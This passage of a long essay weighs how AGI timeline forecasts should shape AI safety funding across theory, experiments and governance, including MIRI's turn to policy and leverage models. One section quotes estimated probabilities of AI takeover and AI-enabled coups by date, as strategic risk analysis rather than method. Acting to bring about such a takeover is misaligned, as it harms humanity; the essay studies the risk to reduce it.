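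*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a direct response, accepts most of Wentworth's premises but rejects the conclusion. Those premises now support the opposite conclusion. Wentworth allowed that timelines matter once there is a nontrivial chance of AGI within about 18 months, and in 2022 most forecasters were confident that there wasn't. If the yearly chance is constant, a four-year median implies a 23% chance of arrival within 18 months and 58% within five years. Even a twelve-year median implies 8% and 25%. Wentworth's argument still works for an update from thirty years to sixty, but few funders now make such updates.

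### Why MIRI put policy first

MIRI changed its programme partly because it expected to run out of time. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It would still fund alignment research, but doubted that the research could succeed in time unless policy gave the field more time.

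MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and growing hope, from a low starting point, for agreements between governments. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to timelines. MIRI already expected AGI fairly soon, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than expected. It had also lost faith in its main research programme three years earlier. In 2023, the public proved more receptive than MIRI had thought possible. A *TIME* article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

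MIRI also moved from one slow kind of work to another. An international halt could take years to negotiate, so the arrival discount alone would count heavily against it. Unlike a theorem, though, an agreement could postpone transformative AI. In the expected value formula, it would change the probabilities p(t) as well as the results v(a, t). Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, who built the Center on Long-Term Risk's spending model, left this effect out. They thought funders had too little power to delay AGI for it to change the results much, especially if AGI was near. But they expected that including it would shift money towards influencing AI development. For anyone who thinks a halt is achievable, it is therefore an exception to the usual rule that short timelines favour fast work.

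One MIRI researcher dissented in the announcement. This researcher thought MIRI's advantage was in research and wanted more of that research to help regulators, for example by working out which measurements a safety standard should use. The researcher also expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation over the following one to three years. A reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work.

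### Empirical research

Experiments produce results quickly. Anthropic's fellows usually write a paper after four months, and even by Wentworth's cautious estimate, an idea takes only 18 months to be deployed. For researchers outside the AI companies, the slowest step may be getting a company to use their findings.

The weakness of experiments is that their results may apply only to the kind of system tested. Cook and Corlouer asked how much of today's research on large language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050, and guessed between 1% and 30%. If the loss happens at a constant rate over the 28 years from 2022, when they were writing, the research loses half its value every 4 to 16 years. (They mistakenly divided by 38 years, which makes the loss look slower.) At those rates, an experiment done in 2026 would keep 52–84% of its value if AGI came in 2030, but only 10–55%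 if it came in 2040.

Moving the forecast from 2040 to 2030 therefore makes current experiments 1.5 to 5 times as valuable, before accounting for the chance of finishing in time. This may be the largest effect of timelines on the technical mix, but the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a guess that spans a factor of thirty. The experiments' value would also probably not decline smoothly. It might stay high for years and then fall sharply when researchers found a better design.

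Daniel Paleka disagreed with Wentworth on this point. He thought that whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones matters more for choosing research than whether AGI is less than ten years away or ten to thirty, though the two questions are closely related. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might fail completely on a new architecture. Paleka expected that, of the findings Anthropic published in 2022, only those on superposition had a chance of carrying over to models other than transformers, the design behind current language models. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

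Wentworth agreed that the architecture question was highly relevant but thought people should study it directly, because the architecture determines the timeline and not the other way round. Adam Jermyn replied that the timeline can also affect the architecture. In his extreme example, humanity loses the ability to make chips, and the long delay to AGI gives researchers time to discover designs that nobody can build today. A funder who hears that timelines have shortened should ask why. If current methods are improving faster than expected, research on current models should get more money. If the reason is a promising new design, some of that research may soon lose its value even though AGI is closer.

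Timelines also affect which experiments to fund. A team of engineers that builds the best available alignment technique into commercial models might be wasting its time if AGI is decades away, as sudo pointed out, but could be very important if AGI is close. The value of experiments that reveal something general about how neural networks learn depends less on timelines. Since these experiments often take no more time than narrow ones, a funder unsure when AGI will arrive should be willing to pay extra for them.

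### Governance

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Wentworth's post, warned that readers would slide from "timelines don't matter much for alignment research" to "timelines don't matter much". Stein-Perlman thought that people in policy rely on timelines to set priorities. Wentworth asked for examples of decisions that depend on them. Steven Byrnes pointed to a discussion that included the idea of buying up chip companies, and Wentworth replied that new competitors would appear within about five years, so the plan would make sense only if AGI was about that close. This is a reasonable objection to long-range forecasting, but it implies that at least one policy depends heavily on whether AGI is five years away or fifteen.

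Work on company policy can produce results within months, because a few executives can change how a company tests its next model. Governments can also act quickly when they don't need a new law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier AI companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

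American legislation takes longer, although Congress has moved fast on AI by its usual standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of advanced AI, went from discussion draft to formal introduction in seven weeks in the summer of 2026 (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). But introduction is an early step. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

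Even a successful bill may not take effect for some time. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs, announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require AI companies to follow safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

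If Congress passed the act in the middle of 2027, which would be quick, most of it would take effect around the start of 2029. In March 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2029. A grant to support the bill would take even longer to have an effect, because the grantee has to hire people, and they have to learn the subject before they can advise anyone.

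Advocates can also try to shorten the delay. Cutting it from 18 months to six would make the postponed measures 6% more valuable if the median timeline is twelve years, and 19% more valuable if it is four. Shorter timelines are therefore a reason to care more about start dates and emergency powers, and to accept a weaker bill if it takes effect sooner. They are less of a reason to give up on legislation, which can matter on nearly any timeline long enough for it to pass.

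Work on other countries' policies generally needs more time. Middle powers have few frontier AI companies to regulate, so they mostly have to gain influence through alliances, trade or treaties. Forethought thinks that building a strong AI safety community in China would take a long time, and that China's attitude is more likely to matter if AGI comes late. It thinks an American company will very likely develop transformative AI if AI research is fully automated by 2027, but that the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead by 2045. Shorter timelines therefore weaken the case for this work, because it is less likely to finish in time and the countries it targets are less likely to be decisive. International agreements are also slow, but they might delay AGI.

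Governance work also depends on who currently holds power. Cook estimated that influence over AI development has a half-life of about 2.8 years, because the companies and people a funder has cultivated may lose their importance. At that rate, 61% of the influence bought today would remain after two years and 8% after ten. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Cook guessed that a dollar bought only 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that this figure would eventually fall to 2%. Funders therefore have to weigh rising prices, which favor buying early, against rapid decay, which favors waiting. This tradeoff is less severe on short timelines because influence bought now would have little time to fade. Laws probably last longer than personal contacts, so the half-life fits lobbying and relationships with companies better than it fits legislation.

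Large changes in timelines should affect governance work, even campaigns for a pause in AI development. Such a campaign has to choose between training local organisers and lobbying the current Congress, and the better choice depends on whether it has two years or ten. Some advocates think good governance work should not depend on timelines at all. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, says that an intervention that any small update could overturn is probably too fragile to work on, though it accepts that not every policy is as robust as a pause. That is good advice about small updates.

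### How far should the shares move?

Knowing which kinds of work gain from shorter timelines doesn't tell a funder how much money to move. That depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that spending *x* dollars on a kind of work does good in proportion to

w × x^η

Here *w* is the weight of that kind of work, which combines its chance of being ready in time with how useful it would be if it were. The exponent η (eta) lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1, doubling the money doubles the results. The closer η is to 0, the faster returns diminish.

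The good done by one more dollar is w × η × x^(η−1). Setting this equal for all kinds of work, as in the logarithmic example, gives the rule

x is proportional to w^(1/(1−η))

Suppose a funder splits a budget evenly between two kinds of work with equal weight, and shorter timelines then halve the weight of one.

| η | Effect of doubling the money | Best share for the kind that lost half its weight | Loss from keeping the even split |
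|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | results × 1.07 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | results × 1.23 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.6 | results × 1.52 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.9 | results × 1.87 | 0.1% | 20% |

When η is close to zero, the shares follow the weights. At η = 0.9, the funder should give almost nothing to the weaker kind of work. Sharp shifts are right only if returns are nearly constant. If returns diminish quickly, the best shift is modest, and a funder who doesn't make it loses very little.

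The same rule applies to theory, experiments and governance. Suppose theory takes five years to produce useful results, experiments take one and governance takes three, and a funder whose median timeline estimate is twelve years has given each a third of the money. If that was the best split, the table below shows what it should become when the median falls to four years.

| η | Theory | Experiments | Governance |
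|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 45% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 90% | 9% |

The table's delays are invented, and real delays vary widely within each kind of work. The table also doesn't account for current models being more relevant if timelines are short, which would shift more money to experiments. Even so, cutting the median timeline by two-thirds reduces theory's budget by only about a third at η = 0.3, and barely changes governance's.

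There is little evidence about the true value of η. Cook used 0.3 for research (90% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.6) and 0.2 for influence (0.1 to 0.5). These are quick guesses, since Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of the model's inputs. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests estimating the figure for research from citations or from how much individual researchers produce, which would at least show how unevenly results are distributed. With Cook's figures, the model's best plans split the money about equally between research and influence, whatever the timeline.

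Other observations suggest that returns diminish quickly, at least for now. Cook and Corlouer noted that funders didn't have enough staff to vet proposals or enough good projects that could grow. Forethought expects the same problem to be severe if time is short. If funders build up their staff and support new organisations, returns should diminish more slowly, and moving more money when forecasts change would then make sense.

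If Cook's guess is roughly right, moderately different forecasts should not lead to very different budgets. *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* compares a forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and 80% by 2050 with one of 15% and 50%, and treats the difference as unimportant. Suppose a funder divides money between work that helps immediately and equally good work that pays off in 2030. At η = 0.3, the slower work should get 44% of the money under the later forecast and 38% under the earlier one, which is a small change given that the probability of AGI by 2030 doubles.

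The rule assumes that the benefits of different kinds of work add up, but sometimes each kind depends on the other. A law requiring companies to use safe methods achieves little if nobody has developed any, and a safe method achieves little if companies ignore it. When two kinds of work depend on each other this strongly, a funder may have to spend more on the one that has become less productive. Suppose the outcome depends on the harmonic mean of what the two achieve, an average that stays low if either is low. If shorter timelines halve what one of them can accomplish per dollar, its share should rise from 50% to 63% at η = 0.3. This could be a reason to keep funding slow governance work when money is moving to experiments.

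The shares also describe the whole field's spending, and a single funder may need to act very differently. Suppose the field divides its money evenly between fast and slow work, and the best share for slow work falls to 27%. If other funders don't react, a funder that controls less than about 46% of the field's money should put all of its own money into fast work, because the field will still be spending too much on slow work. But if several funders reason this way at once, the field will end up spending too little on slow work. Small funders should therefore find out what the others plan to do before responding to a new forecast.

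## Should short timelines get more weight than their probability?

A dollar may do more good if transformative AI arrives soon than if it arrives late, even when the project it pays for would finish in time either way. If so, early arrival deserves a larger share of the budget than its probability alone would justify. This difference also changes how much the budget should shift in response to a new forecast. In the logarithmic example, the best share for early work equalled the chance of early arrival. Suppose instead that early work does three times as much good if AI arrives early as late work does if AI arrives late. A rise in the chance of early arrival from 10% to 20% then moves the best share from 25% to 43%. A rise from 50% to 60% moves it only from 75% to 82%, because most of the money already goes to early work.

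### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for giving short timelines extra weight when almost everyone thought early arrival unlikely. The paper counted arrival within twenty years as early and arrival in the five decades after that as late. Nobody knew how hard it would be to make AI safe in either case. If a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. The benefit of one more year of work is then inversely proportional to the total work the problem will ever receive. Safety work would have decades longer to accumulate if AI arrived in 2080 rather than 2030, so an extra year spent on the early problem should achieve more. People also have a better idea of what would help if AI comes soon than if it comes later.

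Cotton-Barratt put these points into a formula for the value of work on the early problem (S) relative to the later one (L):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work on it is likely to be, and r is the total work it will receive before the deadline. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave guesses for each ratio, and for a fourth ratio used in a different model.

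| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians of the top three rows multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

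That calculation assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that each problem's research effort feeds on itself and grows exponentially, so that raising the total by 1% today still leaves it 1% higher at the deadline. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has had so far, not on how much time remains. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes the later problem about one and a half times as valuable to work on.

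The two models disagree because the 2015 probability, 18% based on the median guess, fell between their thresholds. If work attracts no further work, the early problem should get priority when the chance of early arrival exceeds about 6%. If work compounds, the threshold is 25%. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gave a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033, which is above both thresholds, but the other ratios have changed too. Far more people now work on AI that may come soon, so the early problem is less neglected.

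The guesses behind the direct-work model also varied so much that the lowest figure in each row gives a ratio of 0.12 and the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt's firmest conclusion was that neither problem was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an excellent opportunity on one would often beat a typical opportunity on the other. Cotton-Barratt also took the two models together as a weak reason to put more into early arrival. The guesses vary too much to support a stronger conclusion, such as "three times as valuable".

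The logarithmic example can show how much extra weight future work by other people justifies. Suppose that if AI arrives late, others will add *R* dollars of work on the late problem for every dollar the field spends today. The best share for early work is then

x = p × (1 + R)

up to a maximum of 100%. With a 28% chance of early arrival and *R* = 1, it is 56% instead of 28%. If *R* is 2.6 or more, all of today's money should go to early arrival. But if today's late-focused money goes into growth, and each dollar turns into three dollars' worth of later work, the best share at *R* = 1 is only 37%. A funder who expects AI safety to become a large, well-funded field should therefore put more into early arrival now, unless today's spending is what would make the field large.

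### Hedge or bet?

Ord accepts that early arrival deserves some extra weight, because the world would be least prepared for it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against it by shifting their work towards short timelines somewhat more than the probabilities warrant. Ord's complaint is about the specialists. When Tremlett (2026), in *Propose a debate topic*, asked Effective Altruism Forum readers for debate topics, Ord wrote that the community's position was "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". Ord thought that even if the community's median date was right, it was doing too little for the half of cases in which AI arrives later. Two months later, in *Broad Timelines*, Ord was less sure, writing that specialists were hedging strongly and might be betting, but that it was hard to know what the whole portfolio contained.

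Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most people in the field should focus on short timelines. Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, but did not rest the argument on those dates alone. In *Timelines to what?*, Coefficient Giving staff member tlevin (2026) summarizes much of the case as neglectedness and tractability. If AI takes longer, more people, including world leaders, will turn to the problem, and existing projects will have time to produce results. If it comes soon, people can aim their work precisely, because they probably know which companies will build it, what methods those companies will use, and which political leaders will be in office.

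Greenblatt also thinks short timelines are more dangerous, and that most safety work achieves more where the danger is greater. People may also think better about concrete, nearby problems. Work aimed at a late arrival often does little good if AI comes early, but work aimed at an early arrival should be useful either way.

*Broad Timelines* does not dispute the argument from neglectedness, and grants that for some direct work neglectedness matters more than the chance of finishing too late. On tractability, Ord's description of 2035 partly supports Greenblatt. By then the leading companies may have changed, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI. Nine years before the essay, neither transformers nor large language models existed. It is hard to design a policy for a world that different. Ord therefore advises people preparing for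 long timelines to avoid plans tailored to today's circumstances and to build organisations, fields and movements that can adapt.

Transfer is harder to judge, because Cook and Corlouer's guesses about how quickly experiments on current models lose their value allow for anything from fairly good transfer to very little. Harm can also carry over. One reader objected that AI companies have used the expectation of imminent AI to justify racing to the frontier, which does harm on any timeline. Another replied that the companies would build AGI whatever their justification. The objection applies less to grants to independent researchers than to investments in AI companies.

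Giving short timelines extra weight can also damage credibility if the predictions fail. Ord expects many people to treat the scenario in *AI 2027* as a failed forecast if 2027 passes quietly, and to stop listening to those who publicised it. Cotton-Barratt had the same worry in 2015 about work on early arrival, though he thought people could guard against it. The two describe fear of embarrassment leading to opposite mistakes. Cotton-Barratt thought people would avoid preparing for early AI because they would probably look silly afterwards. Opinion about timelines has changed a great deal since then, and Ord now sees people avoiding long projects instead, because they would feel like chumps if AI made the work obsolete (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

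The dispute had narrowed by the time of that interview in July 2026. Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. But Ord rejected telling everyone to choose only projects with almost immediate results. A slow project that would otherwise do ten times as much good can still be the better choice after the arrival discount. Ord wants people to specialise so that together they cover each plausible period, without each person having to hedge individually.

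The remaining disagreement is partly about how the field divides its effort between short and long timelines, which nobody has measured. Frequent talk of short timelines doesn't settle this, because the field could still be funding work that makes sense only on long ones. If the field already puts 70% of its effort into the next three years, a further dollar there may do less good than one spent on the 2030s, even if early arrival has high leverage. If it puts in 20%, Greenblatt is probably right. tlevin, who works for the field's largest funder, was not sure that the actual distribution was far from what it would be if funding were weighted by leverage. Another reader of Ord's essay thought that specialists were hedging badly against early arrival, with too much alignment research, too little effort to delay AI, and many researchers studying AI's other problems without asking how anyone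 would solve them if time was short.

### What is the saved future worth?

Arguments about leverage usually compare how much a person could reduce the risk on each timeline. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's note on the subject, point out that this leaves out half of the calculation. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

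They measure the value of the future on a scale from 0, for a world that AI has taken over, to 1, for the best achievable future. They estimate it by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all of the world's resources. Good-enough values are those that would lead to a near-best future after enough reflection. The last row covers people fixing their values too early, as well as failures to strike good bargains between value systems.

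| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Good-enough values in power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future** | **0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14** | **0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043** |

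Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which leaves the order unchanged. MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about the future, but both think it would be most valuable if AI research became fully automated around 2035.

The estimates peak in the middle because the risk of a US coup falls as automation comes later, while the risk from a Chinese advantage rises. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% if automation comes by 2027, when AI might improve very suddenly, but only 7% if it comes by 2045. The chance that China gains a decisive advantage rises from 10% to 50% between those dates, and Taylor thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. A US coup therefore contributes about 19 percentage points of risk in 2027, and a Chinese advantage contributes 5. By 2045 the figures are about 2 and 25.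 One reader objected that the note barely explained a major premise, that the United States would lose its lead. The note gives reasons, such as China's growing ability to make its own chips and its strength in expanding industrial production, but does not test them.

By Taylor's estimates, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on a 2035 timeline would have to cut it by more than 1.29 points (0.27 / 0.21) on a 2027 timeline for the earlier date to have more leverage. By MacAskill's estimates, the threshold is 1.54 points. The 2035 timeline has 93% more leverage than the 2045 timeline by Taylor's estimates and 58% more by MacAskill's.

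These thresholds depend mostly on guesses about the two rows that are hardest to estimate, which cover whose values will be in power and how well people will reflect on them. If only the risks of concentrated power and other catastrophes varied with the date, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 would shrink to 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. Taylor called several of the numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection. If Taylor had put successful reflection in 2035 at 42% instead of 55%, 2035 would have had no advantage in Taylor's estimates. Taylor and MacAskill initially expected the longest timelines to come out best, and they warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first.

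The note's formula is more useful than its numbers. It shows that short timelines may not have more leverage even if work on them reduces risk by 20% more, though a two- or threefold advantage would outweigh anything in the table.

The risk itself might also be lower on short timelines than Greenblatt supposes. If AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble current models, which gain a detailed understanding of human values from human writing and may therefore be easier to align than whatever replaces them. Taylor and MacAskill find this the most convincing argument for lower risk, but they still think takeover is more likely on short timelines because progress would be faster and institutions less ready.

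Funders can also try to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups that rely on AI. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend aiming this work at timelines of ten years or more, because it is worth more when humanity is likelier to avoid a takeover. They also expect another decade of study to reveal better opportunities, though AI safety advocates may have less influence by then, especially if governments run the leading projects. Greenblatt considers the case for this work the best argument against focusing on short timelines, but doubts that so much of the work should have this aim or that its leverage is higher later. A funder who cares mainly about preventing takeover has more reason to give short timelines extra weight than one who cares mainly about how the future goes without one.

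### Researchers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill think it's plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet the 30–50% threshold and should focus on short timelines. If AI arrives soon, few people will understand the problem well enough to help, and their time will be extremely scarce. Some of them already work at or with the leading companies.

Money would be less scarce on a short timeline, because people who care about AI safety hold large investments in AI companies and would struggle to spend it all usefully in time. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders concentrate on timelines closer to 2035, which leave time to start organisations and expand them gradually. A slower transition might also let funders spend very large sums on research done by AI systems. Taylor and MacAskill's note appeared in January 2026, when its short scenario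 left almost two years. As of December 2026, the same scenario leaves about one, so spending the money in time has become even harder.

This advice suits a funder with billions of dollars better than one with a few million. A small foundation that pays an experienced researcher to start next month is funding the direct work that Taylor and MacAskill would aim at short timelines, and it does not face the difficulty of spending tens of billions. A large funder can make the same kind of grant until it runs out of such researchers. Each grant's leverage depends on whether people or money are scarcer for that project, so a single foundation can reasonably aim its research grants at the next two years and its plans for growth at the 2030s.

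### When will the important decisions come?

tlevin combines dates and leverage in a single calculation. Instead of asking when AI will reach some level of ability, it asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects on the world. They have probably made some already. They will make others shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous, and still others when they decide what to do with it. On this view a funder should think of a spread of important moments and not a single deadline.

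The distribution comes from a conversation with Greenblatt, who thought that about 15% of the importance lay before 2029 and 40% after 2036. tlevin then multiplies each period's share by its leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
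| Product | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Adjusted share | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

If leverage were 1 in every period, the adjusted shares would match the top row. The multipliers nearly triple the weight on the years before 2029 and cut the weight on the years after 2036 by two-thirds. They come from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey. tlevin thinks they are quite possibly "totally wrong", but finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones.

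The post applies the method to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make this person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. Decision importance breaks the tie in favor of the degree, since going straight to work captures 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 units of importance by 2036, while taking the degree captures 1.4 × 45 = 63.

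With the leverage multipliers, going straight to work captures 90 units and the degree still captures 63, so the student should skip the degree. The degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. For the degree to break even with the multiplier kept at 3, the importance of the years before 2029 would have to fall from 15 units to 6. The decision in this example depends on whether leverage before 2029 is 1.1 or 1.3 times as high as it will be later, and few people could say with confidence which is true for them.

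A funder's budget is less sensitive to leverage than a yes-or-no choice is, but it still depends heavily on it. The next table gives the adjusted share for the years before 2029 under different assumptions. When the importance of those years changes, the shares for the other periods grow or shrink in proportion.

| Importance before 2029 | Leverage 1, 1, 1 | Leverage 2, 1, 1/2 | Leverage 3, 1, 1/3 |
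|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 7.5% | 17% | 26% |
| 15% | 15% | 32% | 44% |
| 30% | 30% | 53% | 65% |

The three leverage figures are for the years before 2029, from 2029 to 2036, and after 2036. Doubling near-term importance would raise the share from tlevin's 44% by 21 percentage points, and removing leverage would lower it by 29, so two funders who agree on when AI will arrive could still reach very different budgets.

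If the survey answers didn't already account for the future's value, Taylor and MacAskill's estimates of it can be added to the same calculation. Their 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios can stand in for the years before 2029, the eight years after that, and everything later. The share for the years before 2029 then drops from 44% to 40% with Taylor's figures and to 35% with MacAskill's. The future's value therefore weakens the case for favoring short timelines, but it matters much less than a threefold difference in neglectedness and tractability.

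Large funders need to be careful with *Timelines to what?* for another reason. Part of the multiplier of 3 reflects neglect, which shrinks as money arrives. A student can treat the multiplier as fixed, because one career choice does not change how neglected the next two years are, but a foundation that supplies much of the field's money cannot. If the foundation moved half its budget to short timelines, the multiplier might fall to 2 or lower, and the foundation would have to redo the calculation. tlevin does not present the 44% as a quota, and adds that the multiplier can reduce the value of some slow investments more than others. A master's degree is useful for many things if AI does not arrive before 2029. Research aimed at a distant arrival loses more value, because the researcher also has to guess what AI and politics will look like by then.

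### Does hope lie early or late?

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists considerations on both sides and concludes that people should perhaps plan for the 30th percentile of their timelines. That would be early 2029 instead of the median of 2030 on Kokotajlo's March forecast, and around 2033 instead of 2038 on Ord's. The rule is easy to remember, but it reduces a whole distribution to one date. Delaney admits that in theory people should weigh their impact across all dates, and adds that staff at AI companies should plan for earlier dates than high-school students should, even if they agree about the probabilities.

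Two arguments on Delaney's list appear to contradict each other. The one Delaney calls "firefighting" assumes that AI will probably go well. Most of the remaining danger is then in worlds where AI arrives unusually soon, so anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should work on those. "Playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, assumes that AI will probably go badly. Humanity then survives mostly in worlds where AI arrives late, so people should work on those longer timelines, where they have a chance.

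Both arguments pick out a group of worlds by how they end, either badly or well. A funder should care about the worlds where extra effort would change the ending. An election campaign gains most from extra volunteers in a close district, and gains little in one that it is sure to win or lose. A common way to model this is to suppose that each unit of effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor. If *d* is the chance of doom, the effect of a little more effort is then proportional to

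d × (1 − d)

This is largest at 50% and falls towards zero at either extreme. The table applies it to three cases. In each, AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and early arrival is more dangerous.

| Doom if early / if late | Early share of doomed worlds | Early share of surviving worlds | Early share of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 5% | 80% | 46% | 77% |
| 60% / 40% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
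| 95% / 80% | 54% | 20% | 23% |

When doom is unlikely, leverage is distributed across timelines almost exactly as doomed worlds are, so firefighting gives nearly the right answer. Playing to one's outs is nearly right when doom is likely, because leverage then follows the surviving worlds. Between these extremes, both approaches give misleading answers. If AI is more dangerous when it arrives early, early arrival has more leverage than late arrival whenever their probabilities of doom add up to less than 100%.

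Someone who agrees with Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of about a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century should give early arrival extra weight on these grounds. Someone who agrees with MIRI that extinction is extremely likely by default should give it less weight. Since informed people hold both views, a funder who is unsure between them should not move much money in either direction because of this argument.

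Neglectedness can also reverse the result for pessimists. In the bottom row, late arrival has about 3.4 times the leverage of early arrival for the same proportional increase in effort. But if the late problem will eventually receive ten times as much work, the median guess in Cotton-Barratt's report, a dollar increases effort on it by only a tenth as much in proportional terms. The dollar then does about three times as much good on the early timeline, even for someone who thinks that timeline is 95% doomed.

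Playing to one's outs, or planning for the worlds where humanity can still survive, is also a poor reason to act less urgently. If humanity survives mainly in worlds where AI arrives late, that may be because someone in those worlds delayed it, through an international agreement or with the help of early AI systems. A pessimist who wants to be in such a world would have to fund the delay now, before the early arrival dates pass.

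## How fast should the money be spent?

The economist Philip Trammell makes the strongest case for saving money to give later, and his argument has little to do with AI. A likely arrival date for transformative AI greatly weakens that argument, but the best spending rate in published models still ranges from 3% to 35% of capital a year.

### The case for patience

At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a dollar invested today becomes about eleven dollars in fifty years. If the return is higher than the discount rate, the yearly rate at which giving loses value by being delayed, those eleven dollars will do more good than one dollar does today, and a funder should invest and give later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) studies this choice when the cost of doing good, the interest rate and the discount rate can all change over time.

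Much of the usual discount rate is simply impatience. A patient philanthropist values a life saved in 2076 as much as one saved in 2026, and so has only practical reasons to hurry. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* raises several, including that humanity might destroy itself before the fund pays out and that people might become so rich that gifts no longer help them much.

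Other funders' impatience strengthens the case for waiting. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models patient and impatient funders who support the same cause. In the simplest versions, the impatient funders pay for everything early on and the patient ones pay for everything later. A patient funder with a small share of the money does far better by waiting than by spending at the impatient rate. If a patient and an impatient funder start with equal sums, Trammell guesses that the patient one should wait about fifty years before starting to spend. If the cause is as broad as human consumption in general, the wait could be a thousand years.

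### What a deadline changes

If money is useless for safety after transformative AI arrives, the yearly chance of that arrival adds to every funder's discount rate, however patient the funder is. With a constant yearly chance and a median of twelve years, there is only a 6% chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived after fifty years. A dollar that grows to about eleven dollars over those fifty years is then worth 64 cents in expectation, so the funder should have given it at once. With a median of four years, the expected value falls to a fifth of a cent.

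Even among people who give priority to humanity's long-run future, patience may matter less than it seems. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* tentatively recommends spending over saving, whether people think the critical period is near or far off. If anything, its author thought the case for saving was slightly stronger for those who think it is near.

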